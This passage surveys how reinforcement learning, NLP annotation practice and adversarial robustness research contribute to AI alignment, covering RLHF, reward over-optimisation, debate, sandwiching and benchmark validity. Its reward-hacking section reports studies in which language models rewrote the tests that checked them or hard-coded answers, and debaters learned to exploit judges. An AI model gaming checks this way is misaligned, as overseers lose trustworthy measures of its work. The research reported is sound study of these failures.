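"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which a paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The human makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.53. A human who considered only their own two items would make two paperclips, worth 1.06. The robot would infer only that $\theta$ is above 0.5 and make 90 paperclips, worth 47.7. Suppose the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, and the robot takes this as a sign that $\theta$ is near the middle. The robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. Compared with making two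 paperclips, this loses 0.06 on the human's items and gains 2.3 on the robot's.

An experiment in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) supports the idea. People did better at a shared task with a robot based on the cooperative game than with one based on ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Many participants thought they had behaved the same way with both robots, so people may teach without noticing it.

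In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues simplified the human's role to watching two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picking the better one. They described this as a special case of the cooperative game, where the human can only state preferences. This removes most of the teaching, but the human no longer has to be able to do the task.

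The agent trained on rewards predicted by a second network, the reward model, which learned to predict people's choices between clips. People kept comparing new clips as the agent trained. On simulated robot tasks, an agent trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched one trained on the true reward. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward. Results on Atari games were mixed, and with human feedback the agent never got past the first level of Qbert.

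Reinforcement learning researchers had been publishing on human ratings and comparisons for most of a decade before Christiano and colleagues scaled up the approach. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, and that a training run cost about $25 in computing.

RLHF for language models replaces the clips with written responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the same set-up as InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. Engineers first train the language model on example responses written by people. The reward model is also a language model, with an extra output for the score.

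### The preference model

People give comparisons, but the training algorithm needs scores. Christiano and colleagues connected the two with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Suppose responses A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, and the chance that a person picks each one is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ gives

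$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

which is the logistic function of the difference in reward. If the rewards are equal, the probability is one half.

If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same prediction, so only the difference between rewards matters. Chess ratings work the same way, and a reward difference of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

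Training adjusts the scores to make people's choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more.

A careless click could therefore do a lot of damage. With a reward difference of 10, the formula gives the worse response about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being chosen, and one mistaken choice adds a penalty of 10. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps the probability of the worse response above 5% and the penalty for choosing it below about 3.

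The formula also assumes that everyone's choices reflect a single underlying reward, so it treats disagreement between annotators as noise. Natural language processing researchers had long had to deal with such disagreement in their own datasets.

### Reward over-optimisation

A reward model only approximates what people want, so a language model trained to score well on it is also rewarded for answers that the reward model wrongly rates highly. Gao and colleagues measured this effect in 2022. Because human comparisons are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and called its score the "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, trained language models to score well on the smaller ones, and tracked the gold reward.

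They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the trained policy gives every response the same probability as the starting policy did and grows as the two differ. If $d$ is the square root of this divergence, the gold reward $R$, measured from the starting policy's average, followed the curve

$$R = d(a - b\,d)$$

when the method of optimisation was best-of-n sampling, which means generating $n$ responses and keeping the one the reward model scores highest. The constant $a$ sets the early gains, and $b$ sets how quickly the reward model's errors cancel them. The slope is $a - 2bd$, so the gold reward peaks at $d = a/(2b)$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, it peaks at $d = 5$, where $R = 2.5$, and is back at zero by $d = 10$. The score from the smaller reward model keeps rising throughout, so a developer watching only that score would see no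 sign of the decline.

Those values of $a$ and $b$ are illustrative. Best-of-n sampling would need about 200 billion responses per prompt to reach $d = 5$. Gao and colleagues tested up to 60,000, or $d \approx 3.2$. They had chosen the curve using data up to 1,000 responses, so it predicted the results at 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, $d(a - b\log d)$, and used far more KL divergence for the same gain.

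*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found over-optimisation in methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, too. The 2022 curve for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold reward.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with a language model judge grading each response against a written list of criteria. On a separate benchmark, the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from the training judge climbed to 72%. Randomly dropping some criteria at each step reduced the decline but did not stop it.

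Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons, which the 2022 study had left unclear. In their model, the largest possible gain over the starting policy is roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards among responses, and $p$ is the fraction of responses relevant to any one prompt. Once $K$ reaches $\log(pM)$, further optimisation has nothing left to gain. More data helps slowly. If $p$ is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm and raises the ceiling by only about 41%.

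Their experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and fitted the predicted dependence on $M$ with an $R^2$ between 0.95 and 0.99. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and the two fits were indistinguishable for the smallest reward model. The experiments too used a large model in place of people, so nobody knows yet whether the law holds for human judgements.

The rise and fall is not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that a reward model that overrates every response by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so selecting by its score does no harm. The damage comes from errors that favour particular behaviour. Collecting new comparisons during training can correct some of these errors. Christiano and colleagues found earlier that an agent trained only on early comparisons sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong without trying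 to score, which kept the game going for ever. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model also slows over-optimisation in language models, but each round helps less than the one before.

### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

Reinforcement learning had names for two failures that now worry alignment researchers. One is reward hacking, as when a robot rewarded for collecting dirt dumps it out so that it can collect it again. The other is goal misgeneralisation, which happens when the reward is right but the agent learns a different goal that earned the same reward in training.

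The standard example of goal misgeneralisation is CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, even though the reward had been correct throughout training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which varying the coin's position over the last 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

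*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied how reward hacking starts in language models. The model had to combine numbers to reach a target. It could edit both the file containing its answer and the file containing the test that checked it. The training reward depended almost entirely on passing the test. The researchers checked the arithmetic separately and counted a response as a hack if it passed the test with a wrong answer.

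Reinforcement learning alone taught two of eight models to cheat. The researchers then tried the common approach of training first on a stronger model's solutions. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were cheats that o4-mini had produced without being told to cheat.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which hadn't cheated before, cheated on 96% of problems after training on these solutions and then on the same reinforcement learning task. Llama 3.1 8B still hardly cheated. When the researchers removed the cheats from the solutions and repeated Qwen's training, its cheating stayed near zero.

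The habit also spread to ordinary coding problems. On the HumanEval benchmark, the share of the Qwen model's passing solutions that relied on tricks such as hard-coded answers rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after. This figure is less certain than the 96%, because another language model judged which solutions used tricks, and its agreement with human labels was only moderate to substantial. The models were also small and cheated openly in a single turn, so the experiment can't show how a more capable agent might hide a hack over a long task.

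Larger models show a similar difference, but the comparison is less controlled. In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of runs and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. The two share an architecture and initial training, but R1-Zero then went straight into reinforcement learning while V3 relied mainly on supervised examples, so the difference could come from any part of the later training. Thaman also found that models that almost never hacked on the standard tasks did so more often on harder ones. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports a similar rise with difficulty across most of its tests of five recent models, so a low rate on easy tasks is weak evidence of safety.

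### What transfers to language models

Reward modelling draws the most on reinforcement learning, but other alignment agendas also work on problems from the subfield. Scalable oversight, including debate, is partly an attempt to keep human comparisons reliable on harder tasks. Evaluation researchers build tests for reward hacking. Goal misgeneralisation is one reason to do interpretability research, because two agents can behave identically in training while pursuing different goals.

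Training in exploration probably transfers least. Much of the older research was about agents that started with no useful behaviour and had to find reward by trial and error, but a language model is already competent when reinforcement learning begins. Experience with simulated robots and Atari games is also less directly useful, and researchers have shifted from inferring rewards from demonstrations towards inferring them from comparisons. Some of the optimisation doesn't need reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling only generates several outputs and selects the best, and Aouad and colleagues liken reward optimisation to picking the best of a series of random draws with noisy information.

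Experience with unstable training is more useful. During RLHF the model generates its own training examples, so the reward model soon has to score responses unlike those it learned from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore warns against thinking of RLHF as supervised training with a different formula. Long tasks may also revive the older problem of working out which of many steps earned a reward that arrives only at the end.

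But reinforcement learning expertise isn't enough. In the Countdown experiment, the flaw in the reward was the same throughout, and the Qwen model exploited it because of a small amount of bad data from an earlier stage. Someone who studied only the reward would have missed that. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* lists reinforcement learning and post-training methods as separate research areas, which suggests the institute sees them as different kinds of expertise.

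### Careers and a dissent

Some reinforcement learning researchers moved into alignment along with the subfield's methods. Jan Leike co-wrote a 2016 paper on agents that are penalised for observing their rewards, worked on the 2017 preference method at DeepMind, and co-wrote Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking in its own training. Anca Dragan published work in 2013 on robot movements that make the robot's intentions clear, helped define the cooperative game at Berkeley in 2016, and co-wrote a 2025 paper proposing a new definition of reward hacking. John Schulman was the lead author of two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, TRPO and PPO, before he and his colleagues at OpenAI used PPO to measure over-optimisation.

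Schulman is the hardest to classify, since much of his influence on alignment came through an algorithm designed for other purposes. These careers don't show what share of reinforcement learning researchers move into alignment, because prominent people are the easiest to trace.

Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the subfield's standard textbook with Andrew Barto, disagrees with much of the alignment project. In a 2023 talk, he argued that AI systems will eventually succeed humans as the most powerful agents, and that people should prepare for this and welcome it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that large language models mostly imitate people and have no real goals, so reaching intelligence requires agents that learn from experience.

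The usual reply to the first argument is that the successors' aims matter even if succession is inevitable. The robot that dumps dirt is good at getting reward, but that is no reason to welcome it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that an employee has their own desires, whereas a machine is misaligned only because its designers couldn't specify the right reward. On that view, a successor's aims would depend on how well people had solved the alignment problem.

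The second argument is stronger against a model trained only to predict text than against one trained with reinforcement learning. The models in the Countdown experiment had a reward to pursue for passing a test, and some learned to get it by rewriting the test. An agent that learned entirely from experience would still need a reward, and someone would have to design that reward correctly.

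## What does natural language processing supply?

Reward models learn from human judgements of text, and researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had years of practice in collecting such judgements and checking their reliability. Alignment researchers adopted their methods and several of their datasets, and some of the people who had built those datasets moved into alignment research.

### Annotation and agreement

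To build an NLP dataset, researchers often have annotators label examples according to written guidelines. Good guidelines settle awkward cases in advance, such as whether a sarcastic compliment counts as positive. Researchers then ask two or more annotators to label the same examples. If the labels often differ, the guidelines may be unclear, or the question may have no single answer.

The raw rate of agreement is misleading, because people agree by chance too. Suppose two annotators give the same label to 80% of items, and each labels 70% of items positive. If they had labelled at random at those rates, both would have said positive on 49% of items and negative on 9%, so they would have agreed on 58%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they covered:

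$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.52$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when a label is rare. If two annotators each flag 5% of a model's outputs as harmful but never flag the same one, they still agree on 90% of outputs, and their kappa is about −0.05.

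Agreement in preference data for RLHF is low by this standard. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four annotators each, and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. Both are weighted kappas, which count small disagreements much less than large ones, so they aren't strictly comparable with the 0.52 above, but they are low even allowing for that.

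The choice of annotators also changes the labels. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), people compared two responses to each of 209 prompts and said whether the first was better, worse or about the same. Trained in-house annotators gave the same label as GPT-4 on 64% of prompts, and annotators hired from the general public did so on 44%. If everyone used the three labels equally often, chance agreement would be 33%, and the kappas (agreement corrected for chance) would be roughly 0.46 and 0.16. GPT-4 isn't a reliable standard of correctness, so these figures don't show which group was more accurate.

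Careful guidelines can produce much higher agreement. For *Value Imprint* (2024), five researchers used a shared list of human values to label the values expressed in Anthropic's preference data. After several rounds of discussion and practice, they reached 0.85 on 200 examples, using Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that works for any number of annotators. Their task was easier, though, because annotators can use a codebook to settle which values a response expresses, while which response is better may depend on the reader.

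### Disagreement as signal

Some disagreement between annotators is noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked at pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. In PRISM, a widely used preference dataset, the median annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of these pairs. In another dataset, PluriHarms, the figure was about a third. Some of these gaps may be justified because the prompts weren't identical, but people who often contradict themselves will also contradict each other.

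Some disagreement about which answer is better reflects real differences in what people want, and a standard reward model can't distinguish this from near-indifference. Suppose 60% of people always prefer a short answer and 40% always prefer a detailed one. The preference formula used in RLHF gives the short answer a reward advantage of $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. It would give the same advantage if everyone were nearly indifferent and picked the short answer 60% of the time. A model that always answers briefly does little harm in the second case, but in the first it always gives 40% of its users the answer they don't prefer.

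If researchers keep every annotator's label instead of only the majority's, they can see where annotators disagree and train a model to predict the disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* found that annotators' preferences diverged on about 39% of the MultiPref pairs and classified the causes. A developer who knows that a disagreement is about length can have the system ask the user what length they prefer.

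This leads towards alignment with plural values (those of many people who disagree), which is harder than serving a single operator. Asking the user works for matters of taste, but not when people disagree about whether an answer would harm someone else, because then somebody has to decide whose judgement counts. Annotation can show the size of the disagreement and which groups hold which view, but not whose judgement should count.

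### Annotation artefacts

Annotators can agree almost perfectly on the labels in a dataset that tests the wrong thing. NLP researchers learned this from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a hypothesis must be true given a premise (entailment), can't be true (contradiction) or might be true (neutral). For SNLI, a large dataset for this task, researchers gave crowd workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

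Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Although it never saw the premises, which the task requires, it labelled 67% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored 52% to 54%, compared with 35% for the same guess. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) applied the same kind of test to ten datasets. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), its models did better than guessing the most common label on six of them.

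The classifier was picking up the crowd workers' habits. Workers often wrote a contradiction by adding a word such as "nobody", a neutral hypothesis by inventing a purpose for the action, and an entailment by making the caption vaguer. They may have learned some of this from the guidelines. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the guidelines' example of an entailment was that there are animals outdoors, and "animal" and "outdoors" were two of the strongest signs of entailment in the dataset.

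Such patterns are called annotation artefacts, and they inflate scores. One of the best inference models of the time scored 86.5% on SNLI overall but 72.7% on the items that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. Deleting the easy items is only a partial fix. Gururangan and colleagues pointed out that removing every contradiction that contains "no" would turn that word into a sign of the other two labels.

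Safety benchmarks have the same fault. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and its current version asks the model to choose between a true and a false answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) gave a classifier six facts about each answer's wording, such as its length and the number of negations. Without seeing the questions, the classifier picked the correct answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and negation helped most. Namjoo and colleagues caution that the pattern isn't purely accidental, because the true answer to a question about a misconception is often a denial. But a model that simply favoured denials would look more truthful than it is.

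An earlier multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA had already been replaced because test-taking tricks worked on it. Namjoo and colleagues cut the new version from 790 pairs of answers to 476, after which their classifier barely beat chance. The problem was far worse in HaluEval, a test for invented answers. Its false answers averaged 11.2 words and its true ones 2.3, so length alone was enough to identify most of the false ones.

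Artefacts can also make a safety method look worse than it is. Researchers use WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, to check whether they have removed that knowledge from a model. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that the longest answer was correct on 42% of the test's questions, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that had lost all the relevant biology could score 42% by always picking the longest option, and its developers might conclude that the removal had failed.

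A model that picks the right answer without seeing the question isn't always taking a shortcut. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a list containing styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the soda can through a shortcut, because it is the only drink, or through reasoning, by inferring that the question is about recycling. *BenchMarker* asks models to guess the missing question and reports a shortcut only when they get the answer right and the question wrong.

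Simple audits can also miss a lot. Namjoo and colleagues' six features were almost useless on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Yet in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), all but one of the reasoning models scored above 80% on PIQA from the options alone. Some of that success may be legitimate, since a model can recognise an absurd option without seeing the question. Still, a benchmark that passes a surface audit may not be reliable for testing stronger models.

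### What benchmarks measure

Artefacts are one reason a benchmark may lack construct validity, meaning that its score is poor evidence about what it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading NLP and machine learning conferences. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 48% of those definitions contested. Alignment benchmarks often had contested definitions because they test for things like "harmlessness".

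The review's percentages are approximate because they rely on experts' annotations, and even specialists agree only moderately about how a benchmark works. In 46 cases, two experts coded the same paper, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a variant of kappa.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested the validity of benchmarks by comparing how they rank models. If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should rank models in a similar order. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Rankings on tests of the same capability, such as reasoning, usually matched well. Rankings on tests of bias, refusal or the detection of unsafe content often matched weakly, and sometimes hardly at all.

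In one item from the bias benchmark BBQ, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on the reasoning benchmarks than to those on the other bias benchmarks. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ is often the only bias result in companies' recent model releases, so a company could report progress on bias when its model had only improved at reasoning.

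Whether a language model graded the answers predicted agreement between benchmarks better than whether the benchmarks claimed to measure the same thing. Weak agreement doesn't prove that the benchmarks are bad, because safety may have several parts that vary separately. Benchmarks for refusing harmful requests and benchmarks for refusing harmless ones ranked models in nearly opposite orders, as one would expect if cautious models refuse more of everything.

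### Sandwiching

NLP's question-answering datasets also let researchers study scalable oversight before any AI system was broadly more capable than people. In a sandwiching experiment, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, researchers choose a task on which a model is better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts check the results only at the end.

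Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version at Anthropic with two existing datasets. MMLU contains exam questions, many of them specialised. QuALITY contains questions about stories of around 5,000 words, too long for participants to read in the five minutes they had for each question. Participants could chat with a 52-billion-parameter model, and the datasets' answer keys replaced the experts.

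| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, 5-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored about ten points or more above both the model alone and their own unaided results. They learned to distrust its long chains of reasoning, to ask it for quotations they could find in the story, and to restart the chat and ask again when an answer seemed doubtful.

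The experiment made oversight easier than it would be in practice, since participants saw the correct answer after every question and could learn which tactics worked. Each result is based on only four people, because the researchers dropped a fifth person from each group who had outperformed the model unaided. Most worryingly, when the group's vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was still wrong on 12% of the QuALITY questions and 19% of the MMLU questions. A model trained on such votes would be rewarded for errors that its overseers felt sure about.

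### Debate on reading comprehension

Researchers also used QuALITY to test debate, and the early results were discouraging. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) found that readers given an argument for each of two answers did no better than readers given no arguments. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments and again found no improvement.

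Debate helped after a change in experimental design. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the debaters could read the story but the human judge could not. Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, in which a single expert argues for one answer that may be wrong.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained models to win debates and found a small but significant increase in judges' accuracy. Training consultants, which argue for one answer without an opponent, was less useful. The judge doesn't learn how strong the other answer is, and no opponent challenges the consultant's weak or misleading claims.

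The hidden story stands in for expertise, since the debaters know something the judge can't check directly. The benefit of debate seems to depend on this difference in knowledge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews later studies in which judges and debaters had the same information. In those studies, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

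In their own experiment, the judges lacked knowledge of the topic rather than access to a text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific developments, such as mirror life, in front of human judges with no expertise in them. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy made no significant difference.

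The improvement is real, but the final score of 57.6% is low for a choice between two answers. With 507 participants across five experiments, or about 100 each, the margin of error is around ten points, so that score is hard to distinguish from chance. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. Combining several judges in a weighted vote worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

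Results with AI models as judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be chance. When several copies of one model deliberated, outnumbered judges were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Training with debate would need far more verdicts than people could give, so developers would probably want models as judges. The early evidence on such training, which Carro and colleagues also review, is also mixed. In one 2026 study, debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. In another, it improved accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

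### What language models displaced

While some NLP researchers were building these experiments, language models were making much of the subfield's other work obsolete. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers about the change. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania said he tried GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on his recent students' thesis topics and realised he could reproduce five years of a student's work in about a month. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI said many of the problems researchers were working on disappeared in a day when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. At a leading NLP conference a week later, people asked whether it would be the last.

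Companies changed direction quickly. Nazneen Rajani, then at the AI company Hugging Face, recalled a manager telling her that researchers who wanted to stay should choose between pre-training, which builds a model from large amounts of text, and post-training, which turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. Post-training includes RLHF, so the new work was close to alignment research even for people who had no interest in its longer-term concerns. In Gates's interviews, which took place before ChatGPT, NLP researchers were already among the most interested in alignment work. The upheaval may have led some of those who were interested to change jobs, but 19 interviews can't show how often this happened.

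Some well-known alignment researchers came from natural language processing. Samuel Bowman helped create the SNLI dataset, co-wrote the 2018 paper on its artefacts, and moved from New York University to Anthropic, where he led the sandwiching study. He told Quanta Magazine that he used to check results submitted to a benchmark leaderboard, and noticed that more and more of the progress came from scaling up simple ideas. Ethan Perez co-wrote the single-turn debate study and worked on the sandwiching experiment at Anthropic. Julian Michael was an NLP doctoral student when Google's influential BERT model came out in 2018. He later led the study of debates over hidden stories, and by 2025 he ran a safety and alignment laboratory at Scale AI.

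Other researchers stayed in NLP. Anna Rogers, a computer scientist in Copenhagen, doesn't think NLP's problems have been solved. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, considers the shift to chatbots a dead end.

### Average scores and rare failures

NLP researchers' evaluation habits come from tasks where average performance is the natural measure. A translation system that makes a poor choice in one sentence out of a hundred is good. But when millions of people use a model, a failure in one conversation out of a hundred thousand may matter more than average performance.

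A benchmark of ordinary size can't reliably detect rare failures. If a model passes all 1,000 items on a safety test, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 tries. With a million conversations a day, that would be about 3,000 failures daily. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 with the same confidence would take about 300,000 items without a failure.

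Combining benchmarks hides more detail. According to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), HELM Safety averages five benchmarks into one score, which people commonly read as a measure of how safe a model is. A model that scores 99% on four of them and 59% on the fifth averages 91%, the same as a model that scores 91% on all five, but the first model might be dangerous in a specific way that the second is not.

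NLP researchers can fairly reply that their subfield also invented ways to deal with this. Gururangan and colleagues split items into easy and hard ones to show differences that an average hides, and reporting each category separately with its margin of error would expose the model that scores 59%. On this view, the problem is that benchmark designers rarely follow the subfield's best practice, as Bean and colleagues found.

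The reply works for failures concentrated in a category someone thought to test, but not for rare, scattered ones, because a random sample of practical size wouldn't contain enough of them. Finding those requires searching for the inputs that cause them, as adversarial robustness researchers had been doing with image classifiers for years.

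## What does adversarial robustness supply?

Adversarial robustness researchers judge a model by its performance on the worst input they allow, rather than its average performance. They first studied a weakness in image classifiers, which could mislabel a picture after a change too small for a person to notice. An input altered this way is called an adversarial example. Alignment researchers borrowed the subfield's method of training against worst cases and, probably more usefully, its strict testing habits.

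### The worst allowed input

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make its average loss small. The loss measures how wrong an answer is. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an adversary inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\ x+\delta,\ y)\right]$$

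Here $\theta$ is the parameters, $L$ is the loss, $x$ is an input with the correct label $y$, and $S$ is the set of changes $\delta$ the adversary may make. For images, $S$ usually caps how far each pixel can move. The adversary picks the change that raises the loss most, and training adjusts the parameters to keep the loss low despite that change. In practice, a program searches for a harmful change to each training image, trains the model on the changed image with its correct label, and repeats this throughout training.

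If the loss stayed near zero even for the worst change, no allowed change could fool the model. But nobody can be sure of finding the worst change to a deep network's input, so a model that withstands every change the search finds might still be fooled by another. Against their strongest attacks, Mądry and colleagues reached 89% accuracy on handwritten digits but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos in ten categories. An ordinary classifier gets about 95% on unaltered CIFAR-10 photos. The robust networks also had to be much larger than ordinary ones.

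A linear classifier is simple enough to work out the worst change by hand. It multiplies each input feature $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and answers yes if the total is positive. With $y = 1$ for yes and $y = -1$ for no, the margin is $y(w\cdot x + b)$, which is positive when the answer is right. If an adversary can move each feature by at most $\varepsilon$, the most damaging choice is to move every feature by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the margin. Each move costs $\varepsilon|w_i|$, so

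$$\text{worst-case margin} = y(w\cdot x+b) - \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

Suppose there are 100 weights of size 0.1 and the margin is 0.5. The sizes of the weights add up to 10, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.06 reduces the margin by 0.6, to −0.1. The classifier now gives the wrong answer, although no single feature changed the total by more than 0.006. The damage grows with the number of features while the size of each change stays the same, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and a large image has a great many features.

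Random changes of the same size would almost never flip the answer. If each feature moves up or down by 0.06 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the total typically shifts by about 0.06, an eighth of the shift an adversary would need to flip the answer. For the same reason, training on random noise protects poorly against adversarial changes. One of Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifiers got 89.4% of adversarial images wrong. Training on adversarial images cut that to 17.9%, while training on noisy images left it between 86% and 91%.

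The formula can also be used to prove that a classifier is safe. With these weights the worst-case margin stays positive for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.05, so no change that small can alter the classifier's answer. Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues in 2018, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter in 2019, published defences for neural networks that come with proofs of this kind. Such a proof covers inputs that nobody has tried, whereas learning theory's usual guarantees allow a small rate of failure.

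Goodfellow and colleagues thought that deep networks were vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the networks it examined were unusually non-linear in the directions of adversarial changes. The calculation above is exact for linear models and only a rough guide for other models.

### Rules for testing a defence

Much of what transferred to alignment research is advice on how to avoid fooling oneself. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) starts with the threat model, a statement of the adversary's goals, abilities and knowledge. For an image classifier, the adversary might seek any wrong label, be able to change each pixel by up to 3% of its range, and know every parameter. Without a threat model, nobody can properly test a claim of robustness, because the people making the claim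 can dismiss any failure as out of scope, and an adversary with no limits can defeat any defense.

The adversary should also know how the defence works, because a defence that relies on its method staying secret fails once somebody discovers it. This rule comes from cryptography, where engineers publish the method and keep secret only a key that they can easily replace.

Carlini and colleagues also insist on adaptive evaluation, in which testers design their attacks for the particular defence in front of them. Earlier attacks were built to beat earlier defences, so stopping them is a very weak test of a new defence. They ask the people who built the defence to try as hard as they can to defeat it, because robustness is a claim that no allowed attack works, and a single counterexample would refute it.

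### Defences that failed

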